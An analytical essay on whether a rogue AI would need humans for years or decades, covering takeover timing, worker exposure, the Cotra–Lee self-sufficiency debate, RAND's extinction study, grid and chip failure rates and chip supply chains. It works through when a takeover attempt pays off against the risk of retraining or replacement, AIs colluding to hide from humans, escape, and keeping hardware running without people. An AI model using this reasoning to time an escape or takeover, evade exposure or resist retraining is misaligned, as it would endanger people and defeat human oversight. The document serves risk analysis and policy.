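In *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that a hostile AI would have little reason to hurry. It does not age, so a delay of a few decades might not matter to it. It could spend that time making itself useful in power grids, finance, health care and supply chains, until people could no longer resist much. Kokotajlo and Lifland give Agent-5 a similar reason to wait. If it started colonising space a few years late, it would lose only a tiny fraction of what it could eventually reach, whereas a rash move might let humans, who still have nuclear weapons, stop it permanently.

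A patient AI could leave people with no usable window, however long it depended on them. Suppose an AI needs human workers for 20 years after it escapes, gains control of them in year 6 and is discovered in year 8. The usable window, from discovery to loss of control, is 6 − 8 = −2 years. People find out two years too late, even though the AI will still need them for another 12 years.

Waiting is also risky for the AI. *Can the AI afford to wait?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that further training might change the AI's goals, or its developers might replace it with a better model. The AI would have to weigh that risk against the benefit of growing stronger. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a takeover attempt has a 20% chance of success today, 50% in a year and 60% in two years, and that each year brings a 30% risk of retraining or replacement. The overall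 chance of success is 20% if the AI acts now, 0.7 × 50% = 35% if it waits a year and 0.7 × 0.7 × 60% = 29% if it waits two. With these figures, it should act after one year rather than wait decades.

Escape would remove part of this pressure, because developers cannot retrain copies they do not control. But developers would keep building new AIs, and a stronger one might find the escaped AI or take power first. If progress is as fast as Lifland and colleagues now expect, an AI in hiding could be out of date within a year or two. Waiting for decades makes sense only for an AI that has no serious rivals or can keep up with them.

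The AIs that escape may also differ from those that stay. An AI that developers trust and promote, like Agent-5, has the least reason to leave. Those that escape may be about to be replaced, or may overrate their chances. One reader commenting on *Can the AI afford to wait?* expects some early systems to try to break out whether or not it is rational. Another thinks AIs of roughly human ability would rather trade, seek legal rights or argue openly for what they want. A hasty escape would be easier to discover in time than the patient one Yampolskiy describes.

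### Refusal, resistance and secrecy

Lee thinks AI-directed human labour could sustain a whole society a decade or more before robots could replace the workers, but he doubts that people would accept it. He also points out that the work is scattered. If the AI needs a metal from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine, so the AI couldn't gather its workers in one guarded place.

This objection is strong against rule by force but much weaker against rule by wages. Scattered workers are hard to guard but also hard to organise. A miner in Chile and a line worker in Ohio would have to learn that they were serving the same AI and then stop work at the same time. Anyone who quit alone would lose their wages and change nothing. A government could order the stoppage itself, so an AI's influence over governments matters more than its hold on any particular workforce.

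Workers can also expose the AI. *Liberty by Design* observes that institutions often avoid breaking the law because employees might refuse to take part, or comply and then alert the public, and that full automation would remove this check. An AI that still needs people would still face it. If each person who knew about a hidden AI had a 1-in-1,000 chance of convincingly exposing it in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of exposure that year would be about 10% with 100 such people and 63% with 1,000. With 10,000, exposure would be almost certain. The AI could stay hidden with many more helpers than that only if nearly all of them didn't know whom they worked for.

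The leak in *AI 2027* illustrates that exposure may not be enough. Karnofsky similarly argues that civil wars and revolutions have warning signs too, yet people can go from peace to fighting very quickly once they see a chance of winning.

Rival powers are another source of resistance, and they may have their own AIs. Karnofsky replies that a balance of power between AIs would not protect humans if the AIs joined forces against them. This happens in *AI 2027*, where only the Chinese AI understands what Agent-5 is doing, and it makes a deal with Agent-5 instead of warning anyone. The deal is one of the more doubtful steps in the story, because the two AIs want different things and the weaker one might do better by exposing the stronger while humans could still act on the warning. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has also objected that the scenario underestimates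 how well people could defend themselves.

An AI that tried to take over in the near future would also have to work towards no longer needing people, so Cotra suggests watching for steps in that direction. It would need to get robots, chips and generators from human suppliers, and investigators could look for the orders.

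## The case for years or decades of dependence

Lee, who doubts that people would take orders from an AI, also thinks an AI would need them for a very long time. In *The AI safety debate is focusing on the wrong threats*, a 2023 article in his newsletter Understanding AI, he argued that intelligence made humans powerful mainly because it let them build large societies full of specialists with specialised equipment. If a modern weapons expert were sent back 100,000 years, he would starve or the nearest Neanderthals would kill him before he could make a gun and rule them.

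The physicist Leo Szilard realised in 1939 that nuclear fission could power a new kind of bomb. Building one took six years, billions of dollars and tens of thousands of people, and President Truman, not Szilard, decided how to use it. Lee thinks an AI that invented a superweapon would likewise need other people's factories and might not keep control of what they built.

An AI that used such a weapon to kill everyone would also kill the people who keep it running. If everyone at Google, Amazon, AT&T and Verizon died, Lee wrote, the internet would soon stop working, along with any AI that ran on it. He therefore expects an AI takeover, if one ever happens, to be gradual and take several decades, with plenty of time for people to change course.

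Others still make versions of this argument. Kaveh (2026), in *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, uses it against the extinction ending of *AI 2027*. He argues that moving the materials for a machine civilisation around the world would take a long time, and that nobody could prepare a worldwide attack unnoticed. Gyges (2026), in *AI Isn't That Dangerous*, says people can unplug an AI, because it constantly needs their electricity, hardware and maintenance. This is true if the AI's owners know where it is running. Gyges would start to worry about an AI that could get its own power, parts and guarded warehouse, but an AI with money could pay people for all of these long before it could build them.

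### Ten years or fifty

In their 2026 debate, Cotra and Lee disagreed widely about when AI will become self-sufficient. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance of happening within 20 years. He put his median at 50 years and the chance that it never happens at 10–20%. Cotra thinks it is more likely than not within ten years, and wrote on Planned Obsolescence that self-sufficient AI might exist within five.

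Cotra and Lee disagree less about how clever AI will become than these dates suggest. Cotra cited a tweet in which Lee said he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary mental abilities within ten years. Lee expects the physical side to take much longer, based on his reporting on robots.

Six years before the debate, Lee went to George Mason University to see Starship's delivery robots, boxes on wheels that carried lunch at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has since grown a lot, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee didn't think they needed any technical breakthrough, and he couldn't say exactly why they hadn't spread further. He suspects that making them reliable and easy to repair took a lot of engineering, that they still needed human maintenance, and that delivering lunch didn't earn much.

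Lee thinks self-driving cars are a similar case. A decade ago, the software of the robotaxi company Waymo handled 99% of situations correctly, but it was very hard to predict when it would reach 99.99%. Now that the cars work, Waymo still needs years to build enough of them and get regulators' approval. He expects 10 to 20 years to pass between the first prototype robot with all of a person's abilities and a world with 100 million to a billion cheap, repairable ones.

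That range is plausible even if nothing goes wrong. If factories make 10,000 capable robots in the first year and double their output every year, the total passes 100 million in the fourteenth year and a billion in the seventeenth. If output quadruples every year instead, the total passes 100 million in the eighth year. Lee's estimate therefore depends on how fast production can grow and how many robots an AI would need.

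In a footnote to her post, Cotra replies that she doubts regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the technology could do the work. The industry doesn't mainly sell to consumers, faces little regulation and likes new technology, and AI companies are already trying to automate their own research. If a supplier were slow to automate, an AI company could take over that work itself. Cotra also expects earlier AI systems to have automated much of the supply chain by then, so the last generation would fit into it quickly.

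She pointed out in the debate that AI companies already want more chips than TSMC can make, so there will be strong economic pressure to build more fabs. Lee agreed that more fabs would be profitable, but he wasn't sure that replacing the workers would help much. If a fab ran no faster without them, its owner would save only a few thousand salaries. The experts' unwritten knowledge might be the scarce resource.

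Lunch delivery seems a poor guide to how fast automation will spread through chip making, where the profits are far larger. But Cotra's footnote describes AI companies and chip designers better than the rest of the supply chain. Regulators watch power plants and grids closely, and an AI company could hardly take over every mine and port it relies on. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, asked about the thousands of upstream components whose production people have less reason to automate. Cotra answered that general-purpose robots would do most of this work, much as a single AI model learned to code, hold conversations and write essays around the same time. Her two-year estimate therefore starts only once such robots are good enough, whereas Lee starts counting when someone has a working prototype.

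Lee also thinks general-purpose robots may not be the cheapest option. He expects companies to use specialised machines, such as robots bolted to a factory floor, for 95–99% of a job and to hire a person for the rest. An economy like that could grow enormously and still stop within days if the people left. Companies would have little reason to automate the last few percent, but an AI that wanted independence would have a reason to do so.

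Lee and Cotra each named evidence that would change their mind. Lee would expect self-sufficient AI sooner if the number of humanoid robots grew quickly, even if the robots had poor hands, because people could redesign machines with bigger knobs for them. Cotra would expect it later if general-purpose robotics stagnated over the next couple of years, or if automation stopped spreading through chip and power production.

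### Why an AI might spare the people it needs

If Lee is right, an AI that wanted to survive would have to keep people alive for decades. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, makes this argument against Yudkowsky's scenario in which everyone dies within the same second. It argues that killing everyone would be "suicide" for the AI, because nobody would be left to run the power plants or replace worn-out chips.

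A superintelligence might be able to work out how to do all those jobs, but AI Impacts argues that until it had run a grid and a fab, it would be staking its future on untested skills. Good robot hands wouldn't be enough, since most people have excellent hands and still can't do most skilled jobs. The AI could practise first, but people would notice an AI making semiconductors much more easily than one lying about its goals. It could also try to enslave or persuade the workers it needed, but they are scattered around the world, and it couldn't pick only the ones who were easiest to persuade.

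The point about practice is weaker if Cotra is right about how automation will spread. Companies would then ask AIs to run fabs and power plants and pay to train them for it, so an AI could test almost every skill it needed without doing anything suspicious.

The argument also assumes that the AI cares about the distant future. AI Impacts accepts that it might not, but says that such an AI would also have less reason to seize resources and kill everyone. Some people do kill others and then themselves, and an AI might do something similar.

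One reader objected that the post overstates these problems because it doesn't try to solve them from the AI's point of view. The reader agreed that an AI would need people for some time, and thought the interesting question was how long. The post makes a good case that a careful AI would secure its supplies before killing everyone, but it doesn't estimate how long that would take, which could be anywhere from two years to fifty.

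Whether the AI holds back also depends on how safe it is to wait. Suppose, with invented figures, that it has a 40% chance of keeping its machines running if it kills everyone today, and a 95% chance once it has practised every step. If the chance that people stop it during the practice is *q*, waiting works with probability 0.95 × (1 − *q*), which is better than attacking now if *q* is below about 58%. An AI that was better off waiting would have reason to bargain for the power, parts and repairs it couldn't get elsewhere, but one that expected people to shut it down soon might attack immediately.

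Dependence also matters for forecasts of extinction. Franzen (2026) reports in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI causing human extinction within the next decade at more than 10%. Lee gives self-sufficient AI less than a 10% chance even within 20 years. Someone who accepts Lee's figure can reach Hubinger's only by including cases in which the AI destroys itself along with humanity, through recklessness, indifference or a mistake about what it needs.

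### RAND's attempt to describe an extinction

RAND, an American policy research organisation, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in 2025. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, described its method in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician tried to disprove their own hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They asked whether an AI could kill every human, not whether it would try, and they did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction. They examined three threats that an AI might exploit.

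| Threat | Main obstacle | The team's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | The world's 12,000 or so warheads could not hit everyone or irradiate all usable farmland, and some people would survive the nuclear winter | No plausible way for AI to cause extinction |
| Engineered diseases | A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and the AI would have to reach communities that had cut themselves off | The team could not rule out extinction |
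| Heating the planet with very powerful greenhouse gases | The AI would have to arrange production of a few hundred million tonnes without anyone stopping it | A true extinction threat, though AI's part in it is unclear |

Vermeer's team concluded that to cause human extinction, an AI would have to aim at it, control the necessary physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and be able to keep operating without people.

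The last requirement matters most in the disease scenario. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the study at length, explains that maintenance workers would disappear as the pandemic spread, while the AI still had survivors to find. According to the study, the infrastructure that AI currently depends on would then "almost certainly shut down", and an AI needs either human helpers or "generally capable robotics" to act in the physical world. With the helpers dead, the AI would need enough robots both to keep its power and computers running and to hunt for survivors.

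In the greenhouse scenario, the gases last for hundreds or thousands of years, so an AI that had released enough of them might not have to keep running until the end. Vermeer says an AI would fail without all four abilities, but The Sociable reports that this scenario requires at least large-scale manufacturing, concealment and intent, and doesn't list survival without people. Dependence is therefore much weaker protection against an AI that doesn't care whether it survives.

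Critics of the study object that a superintelligence would not have to choose from RAND's three threats. This is a serious problem for the hypothesis, because three examples could disprove it but could not rule out every other scenario. The team itself calls the greenhouse scenario a "potential falsification". Critics also think RAND puts too much weight on robots in the disease scenario, since an AI could pay or trick people into doing much of the early work. The AI would still lose that help once those people died.

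Their strongest objection is that conquerors rarely need to kill everyone. In May 1940, German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, and the Netherlands, a country of about nine million, surrendered. The bombing killed roughly one in every 8,000 inhabitants. It didn't win the war by itself, because the Dutch army had already been fighting for days, but the invaders took control without wiping out the population. An AI that gained control in this way could keep people working for as long as it needed them and decide later what to do with them. This doesn't conflict with the findings of RAND's team, which deliberately studied only extinction. A separate RAND report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, calls the risk of losing control of AI "increasingly plausible".

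### Losing control while AI still needs people

Lee forecasts that an AI would take 50 years to become self-sufficient, but humans could lose the ability to stop it much earlier if it gained control of the workers it needed.

Lee doubts for other reasons that an AI would gain power so early. In a comment on Understanding AI, he answered Karnofsky by imagining an AI with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million remote workers. He argued that it would need large factories to build an army, and that local officials would want to meet the chief executive before issuing a permit. Workers would realise what they were making, and some would tell the government. If it built the factories on a deserted island instead, it would first need a port and an airport, and the US government would probably notice the deliveries.

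In *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, a 2025 review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book in Understanding AI, Lee added that people could ask other AIs for help. He expects rival companies to match the first superhuman AI within months, so a rogue AI would have to outwit people advised by the second-best AI. That is a good reason to doubt it would win easily, provided the other AIs are trustworthy.

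His comment about factories applies best to an AI that tries to build its own army. Another reader pointed out that Amazon warehouse workers already follow a computer's instructions on what to pack, and that drivers follow Google Maps. Lee couldn't see how an AI would get from traffic jams and toy drones to taking over the world. But he agreed with a different reader that people would be in trouble if they put AI in charge of everything and it turned against them. An AI could also take over the entire internet without owning any robots. Franzen reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that AI could do this in 6 to 12 months.

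Lee proposes keeping people in control of weapons, power plants and other important infrastructure. He cites a 2015 cyberattack that cut off power to about 200,000 Ukrainians. Utility workers restored it within hours by bypassing the computers. His confidence that there will be time to change course therefore depends partly on people choosing to keep such workers and manual controls for decades.

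Long dependence on people rules out early extinction only if the AI wants to survive and understands what it needs. Even then, it does not rule out mass killing. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* treats takeover and the deaths it might cause as separate questions. Killing many people might help an AI seize or keep power, and failed takeover attempts could be deadly too. Later, the AI's industrial expansion might kill people by default. Dependence would delay that expansion, but the AI could still kill a great many people while sparing the workers it relied on.

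Governments could also try to prolong the dependence. A RAND paper on advanced AI and robotics recommends favouring specialised robots over general-purpose ones and banning especially dangerous combinations of abilities. It warns that most, if not all, comprehensive restrictions would harm a country's economic competitiveness. The policy might cost little if Lee is right that specialised machines are cheaper for most jobs anyway. But a country that restricted general-purpose robots would fall behind any rival that didn't if Cotra is right that they will automate the chip industry.

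## How long existing computers and power plants would run without people

Lee wrote that the internet would soon stop working if the people who run it died. AI Impacts expects that power plants would also soon stop without their operators, but estimates that AI chips last five to seven years. It is probably right to treat them separately, because most of an unattended grid would fail within days, while many chips would work for years if they had power and cooling.

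### What keeps each kind of power plant going

In *When the zombies take over, how long till the electricity fails*, from the question-and-answer column The Straight Dope, Una gives a reader's question a serious answer, drawing on months spent in power-plant control rooms. The column is undated but was written after the North American blackout of August 2003, when coal supplied about half of US electricity. Coal's share has since shrunk a lot, so Una's figures are a better guide to individual plants than to today's grid. The table gives these figures for every type of plant except solar, which Una barely mentions.

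| Plant | Fuel on hand | Running time with nobody there | What usually stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 45–60 days in the yard, but only 8–24 hours in the bunkers that feed the burners | Many stop within 12–18 hours | An alarm nobody answers, or bunkers nobody refills |
| Gas | Almost none on site; pipelines hold their pressure for 1–3 days | About three days for a simple turbine, one or two for a plant that also runs on steam | Falling pipeline pressure |
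| Nuclear | About 500 days between refuellings | A few days to a week | An event that requires an operator to respond |
| Hydro | Weeks or months of water behind the dam | Days or weeks | Equipment failure |
| Solar | Needs none, but works only in daylight | Panels can last 30 years, though their electronics often fail sooner | Many systems switch off when the grid does |

A coal plant can stop even with two months of fuel in its yard, because someone has to bulldoze the coal onto a conveyor. If nobody does, the plant's output may start to fall after two to four hours. Coal plants also raise a critical alarm every one to three hours on average. If nobody responds, the plant may *trip*, meaning it shuts itself down and disconnects from the grid.

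These running times assume an empty control room. If an AI had taken over a plant's control software, it could respond to the alarms itself, and only fuel and breakdowns would limit how long the plant ran. A nuclear plant might run for a year or more before it needed refuelling, which takes many specialists. A hydro plant could run until an essential part wore out. The coal plant would still stop in about a day unless the AI could drive the bulldozers that move the coal.

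### Why a grid can fail when demand disappears

Grids store little electricity, so generators have to produce almost exactly what customers use from one second to the next. If demand suddenly drops, the surplus energy speeds up the spinning generators and the grid's frequency rises. In North America, where the grid runs at 60 hertz, the frequency at first rises each second by

60 × surplus / (2 × *H*)

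If a tenth of demand vanished at once, a tenth of the grid's output would be surplus. The frequency would then rise at a rate that depends on *H*, the number of seconds for which the energy stored in the spinning machines could supply the grid. With an *H* of 4 seconds, a 60-hertz grid would speed up by 60 × 0.1 / (2 × 4) = 0.75 hertz every second. Automatic controls normally throttle the turbines in time. If they don't, plants disconnect to prevent damage. When too many disconnect, the grid has too little power, the frequency falls, and more plants disconnect.

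Disconnecting a plant from the wider grid can't easily avoid this. A contributor to *How Long Would The Lights Stay On*, an online discussion, points out that Hoover Dam could keep generating only if someone or something kept matching its output to the remaining load. This gets harder as the grid gets smaller, because each load that is switched off is a larger share of the total.

In August 2003, more than 265 power plants shut down within a few hours even though staff were trying to keep the system running. Staff kept an island of nearly 6,000 megawatts running in western New York and used it to restart the grid days later. Una expects that with nobody working, scattered blackouts would begin within 4–6 hours and most of the United States and Canada would lose power within 24. After a week, only a few abandoned sites would still be supplying power.

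An AI in control of the grid could keep some computers running longer by cutting off other customers in an orderly way and isolating, say, a hydro plant and a data centre from the rest of the grid. It would have to do this before the grid collapsed, because restarting is hard. Coal plants are slow to restart, as NRDC's *How the Energy Grid Works (Well, Most of the Time)* explains, and many large plants need outside power to start at all.

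In a strike, unlike a massacre, households would keep using electricity, so the grid would keep most of its demand. Managers might also run some plants themselves, but coal plants would still run out of coal.

### A data centre with its own power

A data centre that makes its own electricity is safe from failures elsewhere on the grid, and an AI could match demand to supply by running more or fewer chips. But the fuel may not last long. According to National Geographic, most backup generators would run for only a day or two without people to refill the tanks and check the oil. Gas turbines on site would stop when the pipeline lost pressure. A direct line from a dam or a reactor would be much better, provided the AI could operate the plant.

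Solar panels with batteries need no fuel, but a large AI would need many of them. Nautilus Data Technologies' *GPU Density Benchmarks 2026* lists the power draw of a standard server with eight AI chips as about 10.2 kilowatts and that of a rack of 72 newer chips as 120–140 kilowatts. If panels produce an average of a fifth of their rated power, allowing for nights and clouds, the server needs 10.2 / 0.2 = 51 kilowatts of panels, or about 130 panels of 400 watts each, plus batteries for the night. A 100-megawatt data centre would need 1.25 million panels. An AI that fell back on solar power could run some servers with the panels from one large roof, but it would probably lose most of its computing power.

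### How fast the chips fail

The best-known failure rate for AI chips, 9% a year, comes from Meta's training of Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) covers 54 days of training on 16,384 chips, with 419 unexpected interruptions. Meta attributed 148 of these to faulty chips and another 72 to the chips' memory. Scaled up to a year, that gives

(148 + 72) / 16,384 × 365 / 54 ≈ 9%

If 9% of the working chips fail each year and nobody replaces them, the share still working after *t* years is 0.91 to the power *t*, which is 75% after three years, 52% after seven and 39% after ten. At that failure rate, an AI could keep most of its chips for about seven years without a chip factory.

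Press reports often give chips a much shorter life. Gulf News' *AI's $400-billion problem* cites the 9% figure but also reports a claim that AI chips last two or three years. Both can be true, because a company may replace a working chip when a better one comes out. Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* describes a newer chip that supposedly does five times the work of an older one on twice the power. An AI that couldn't get new chips would have no reason to throw the old ones away. Goedecke also mentions Google's claim to have eight-year-old AI chips in constant use. He adds that the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that the business had never retired a server with A100 chips, which NVIDIA introduced in 2020.

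The longest detailed record comes from Titan, a supercomputer that ran at Oak Ridge National Laboratory from 2012 to 2019, but estimates of chip survival based on it differ widely. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, takes the average time to failure as 2.8 years and so assumes that about 30% of chips fail each year, which would leave about 34% after three years. Goedecke finds that more than 95% of the chips in the best-cooled part of each cabinet survived that long.

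The raw counts support Goedecke. *SSH-Net* (2026), a statistical study of the Titan data, lists 4,220 first failures among 19,319 chips, so only about 22% had a recorded failure. The 2.8 years may be the average for only the chips that failed, in which case *GATE*'s rate is much too high. *SSH-Net* also finds that chips at the top of a cabinet, where the air was warmer, failed more often than those at the bottom. An AI could run its chips slower and cooler than a company would to make them last longer.

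But Titan's chips were much simpler than today's. *Leto* (2026), a paper on crash recovery, cites a finding that uncorrectable memory errors are 3.2 times as frequent on NVIDIA's H100 as on the older A100.

### Interrupted, broken or dead

The 9% figure is too pessimistic because it counts every interruption that Meta blamed on a chip as the loss of that chip. *Leto* reports that restarting on the same hardware fixed 22.7% of failures across 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, and 73% in a separate study of 256 chips. The two figures differ widely, and both include failures unrelated to the chips, but they show that the hardware is often still usable after a crash.

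Newer data from Meta also point to causes other than dead chips. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers in a job with about 32,000 chips, or about one per server every 14 months. After Meta had fixed some common problems and isolated misbehaving chips, faults in the chips' own computing circuits caused only 7.4% of the interruptions. Memory faults were the largest cause, at 22.9%.

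An AI could handle many of these problems through software. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,168 chips at the University of Illinois over 855 days. Many errors needed only a reset or a reboot, and the average server was available 99.5% of the time. One memory error lasted 17 days because no monitoring alerted anyone to reset the chip. Software can also find the worst machines and stop using them. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024) reports that engineers at Meta cut the failure rate of large jobs from 14% to 4% by identifying and removing 40 bad servers.

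In another way, the 9% figure is too optimistic, because a chip is useful only inside a working machine. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) reports that when one component of a Google server fails, the whole machine stops. If a server needs all eight of its chips and each has a 9% chance of failing in a year, the server has a 47% chance of lasting the year without a chip failure (0.91 to the power 8). Over half the servers would be down within a year, even though 91% of the chips still worked. An AI could recover much of this loss by moving working chips into working servers, or by configuring servers to run without the failed chip, if their design allowed it.

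Figures from IBM imply a somewhat slower loss of machines. According to *ReviveMoE* (2026), IBM saw hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month, and the vendor had to repair many of the failures. If every failure permanently disabled a machine, half the machines would be gone in 14 to 34 months.

### Pumps and power units

Cooling can fail much faster than chips do. A rack of 72 chips gives off about 130 kilowatts of heat. If its cooling loop held 100 litres of water and the heat could no longer get out, the water would warm by about 0.3°C a second, or 30°C in just over a minute and a half. The chips would slow down and shut off before they were damaged, but any AI running on them would stop.

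Pumps and power units matter more than single chips because many servers share them. Suppose, with invented figures, that a hall of servers depends on five shared items, including a pump and a main power unit, and that each has a 10% chance of failing in any year. If the loss of any one stops the hall, the chance that the hall is still running after three years is 0.9 to the power 15, or about 21%, even though three quarters of its chips would still work. If every item has an identical backup that takes over automatically, the chance rises to about 68%. Real data centres do have such backups, but a leak or a power surge can disable an item and its backup together.

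Existing records don't show how often this would happen. Salpekar and colleagues attribute 2 of 678 interruptions to cooling, and *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that 0.051% of the switches connecting Alibaba's servers had a critical error in a given month. But staff at these data centres changed the filters, treated the cooling water and replaced worn pumps, and the rates would be higher without that maintenance. None of the eight system-wide outages that Cui and colleagues list came from a chip error. Networks caused three, file systems two, maintenance two and a tornado one.

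### How much of the repair work machines can do

Diagnosis is already largely automatic at Google. A server there has more than 100 replaceable parts, any of which might be at fault. When a server fails, software runs hours of tests, and an AI system built by Wen and colleagues identifies the likely faulty part and prescribes a repair. The system cut downtime for servers with GPUs by 18.3%. A technician makes the repair, which is often just unplugging a part and plugging it back in. If several attempts fail, the server goes to human experts.

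TechRadar's *Meta is testing robot arms inside data centers* reported in September 2026 that Meta was testing robots on the simplest of these jobs, such as restarting machines and handling network connections. The article's headline says the robots could replace up to 80% of the human workload, but that figure comes from one worker's fears.

Heavier repairs are further from being automated. In modern liquid-cooled racks, a technician can disconnect one tray of chips without draining the whole loop, but the hardware vendor RDP says the job still takes training, lifting equipment for trays of 30–60 kilograms and a leak check afterwards. It also takes a spare tray, and if the spare has to clear customs, a four-hour repair becomes a two-week outage. An AI cut off from suppliers would have to take spares from failed machines or set aside some working ones.

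Turyshev (2026), in *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers*, models a one-megawatt data centre in orbit with no crew, where robots swap standard cartridges. It needs about 70 unplanned repairs or replacements of worn-out parts a year, on top of more than 300 scheduled upgrades. At the same rate, a 100-megawatt data centre on Earth would need about 19 such unplanned jobs a day. The true number could be lower because conditions in space are harsher. But Turyshev's station has hardware designed for robots and gets several tonnes of supplies a year, and an escaped AI would probably have neither.

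### Rebuilding from scavenged parts

An AI might not need to keep any data centre running. In an online exchange, Steven Byrnes asked a critic to imagine that everyone on Earth died at once, leaving a single AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann. The AI runs on one chip and has a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots. Whenever the robots scavenge another chip and panel, the AI can run another copy of itself. The robots can also build more robots from parts they find.

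The critic had said that such equipment depends on modern industry and would stop working within weeks or months. Byrnes asked what exactly would break, noting that solar cells can work for 30 years and chips reportedly last for decades. He argued that the AI would take extremely good care of its chips and could find more in houses and data centres, and that robots could repair one another. He pointed out that students have built fingerless robots for $20,000 that can vacuum and cook a meal under remote control. He granted that the AI would need a long time to learn to make new chips, but he thought it would have that time.

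The critic answered that the grid would collapse within days and power stations would break down within weeks or months. This agrees with Una's estimates, but it doesn't affect an AI that isn't on the grid, which is why Byrnes had included the solar panel. He admitted that home solar systems where he lives shut down when the grid does. He said a resourceful electrical engineer could get around that with car batteries, wires and the electronics already attached to the panels.

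The critic then said they had not realised the AI was off the grid. Given that assumption, they agreed it could rebuild supply chains from scratch, though painfully and slowly.

The exchange did not settle how slowly this would happen. The critic had guessed earlier that AIs which lost modern industry before automating it would need at least 300 to 3,000 years before they could keep producing robots, but gave no calculation, and Byrnes offered no timetable. In the debate between Cotra and Lee, Lee gave an example that supports the critic, a robot that works for only a week before a motor in its elbow wears out. Yet Lee also said that an AI that needed only a thousand robot bodies could get by with ones that broke down every week if it constantly repaired or replaced them. An AI with only two robots would have far less margin, since both might be broken at once.

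Byrnes and his critic also disagree about how much computing power the AI would need. Byrnes thinks one chip might be enough for an AI of human ability, while the critic expects the first AIs that could do all this to need far more. A 400-watt solar panel averages about 80 watts, and NVIDIA's B200 chip can draw 1,200 watts, so running one constantly would take about 15 panels. Two robots might be able to collect that many from nearby roofs. If the AI needed a full rack of 72 chips, it would need about 1,600 panels and a working cooling system before it could start scavenging.

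Byrnes did not claim that everyone dying at once was realistic. After an ordinary escape, people would still own the chips and panels and could stop two robots from taking them. Scavenging would help an AI survive after people were gone, but would do little to help it overcome them.

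## What it takes to make new chips without people

An AI would eventually need new chips, however well it maintained its old ones, and making them is probably the hardest job on Cotra's list. Turning a blank silicon wafer into finished chips can take six months and involves hundreds of tightly controlled steps, according to the *Strategic report* in the Dutch company ASML's annual report for 2025. That covers only the work inside the fab, and the rest is done in mines, chemical plants and assembly lines on several continents.

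### From quartz to a finished server

Companies make silicon by heating quartz with carbon, then purify it until fewer than one atom in a billion is anything else. Wafer makers melt the pure silicon in a crucible, slowly pull out a single large crystal and saw it into discs. The silicon can come from ordinary quartz, but the crucible has to be made from exceptionally pure quartz. Most of that comes from two companies that mine around one small town, Spruce Pine in North Carolina. Hurricane Helene stopped both companies in September 2024, though they were working again within weeks.

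Inside the fab, machines build up each chip in layers. For every layer, they deposit a thin film on the wafer, cover it with a light-sensitive coating, project a pattern onto the coating and etch away the film that the pattern leaves exposed. The supply chain is narrowest at the projection step, called lithography. ASML is the only company that makes extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest patterns. It has 5,100 suppliers and buys in about 80% of its materials and parts. The optics come from the German firm Carl Zeiss SMT. According to an analysis of ASML's accounts on the blog longform.social, Zeiss's capacity limits how many machines ASML can make.

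An AI chip also needs fast memory. In a packaging process that TSMC calls CoWoS, machines mount processors and stacks of high-bandwidth memory on a shared base so that data can move quickly between them. Other companies then test the packaged chips and build them into servers.

| Step | Main suppliers | What people still do by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Quartz and pure silicon | Two mining companies for crucible quartz; a handful of firms, including Wacker and Hemlock, for the purest silicon | Drive excavators, repair furnaces and chemical plant |
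| Wafers | Five firms make most of them, led by Shin-Etsu and SUMCO of Japan | Load crucibles, look after crystal pullers and saws |
| Lithography | ASML alone for EUV; ASML, Nikon and Canon for older types | Install, align and service the machines |
| Deposition and etching | Mainly Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron | Open the chambers, clean them and replace worn parts |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | Much the same maintenance as in other fabs |
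| Packaging | TSMC for most leading AI chips, with ASE and Amkor | Load materials, set up machines, trace faults |
| Testing | Advantest and Teradyne make most of the testers | Change the fixtures that connect chips to a tester |
| Server assembly | A larger group, including Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron | Fit boards, cables and cooling plates |

Some of these suppliers would be much easier to replace than others. TSMC's annual report for 2025 lists five main suppliers each for wafers, chemicals, lithographic materials, gases and polishing supplies, so the company could probably cope with losing one of them, but it can buy EUV machines only from ASML.

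### How much of a fab runs itself

In modern fabs, including TSMC's, automated systems rather than people carry the wafers. TSMC's software uses AI to decide which machine each batch goes to next, and other AI systems check for defects and failing equipment. TSMC says it is also introducing robots to make its staff more productive.

Chipmaking still needs more staff every year. TSMC had 83,825 employees at the end of 2024, 90,557 a year later and 91,353 by the end of February 2026. ASML has over 44,000 employees, though it expects to cut about 1,700 jobs, many of them in management.

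Lee guessed in the debate that fabs had already automated most of their routine work and kept people on because machines sometimes need fixing. TSMC's figures fit that guess. At the end of 2025 it had 44,690 professionals and 24,917 technicians, so much of its workforce solves problems rather than moving things. An AI could do much of the professionals' work on a screen, but it would need robots, or people following its instructions, to open a machine and change a part.

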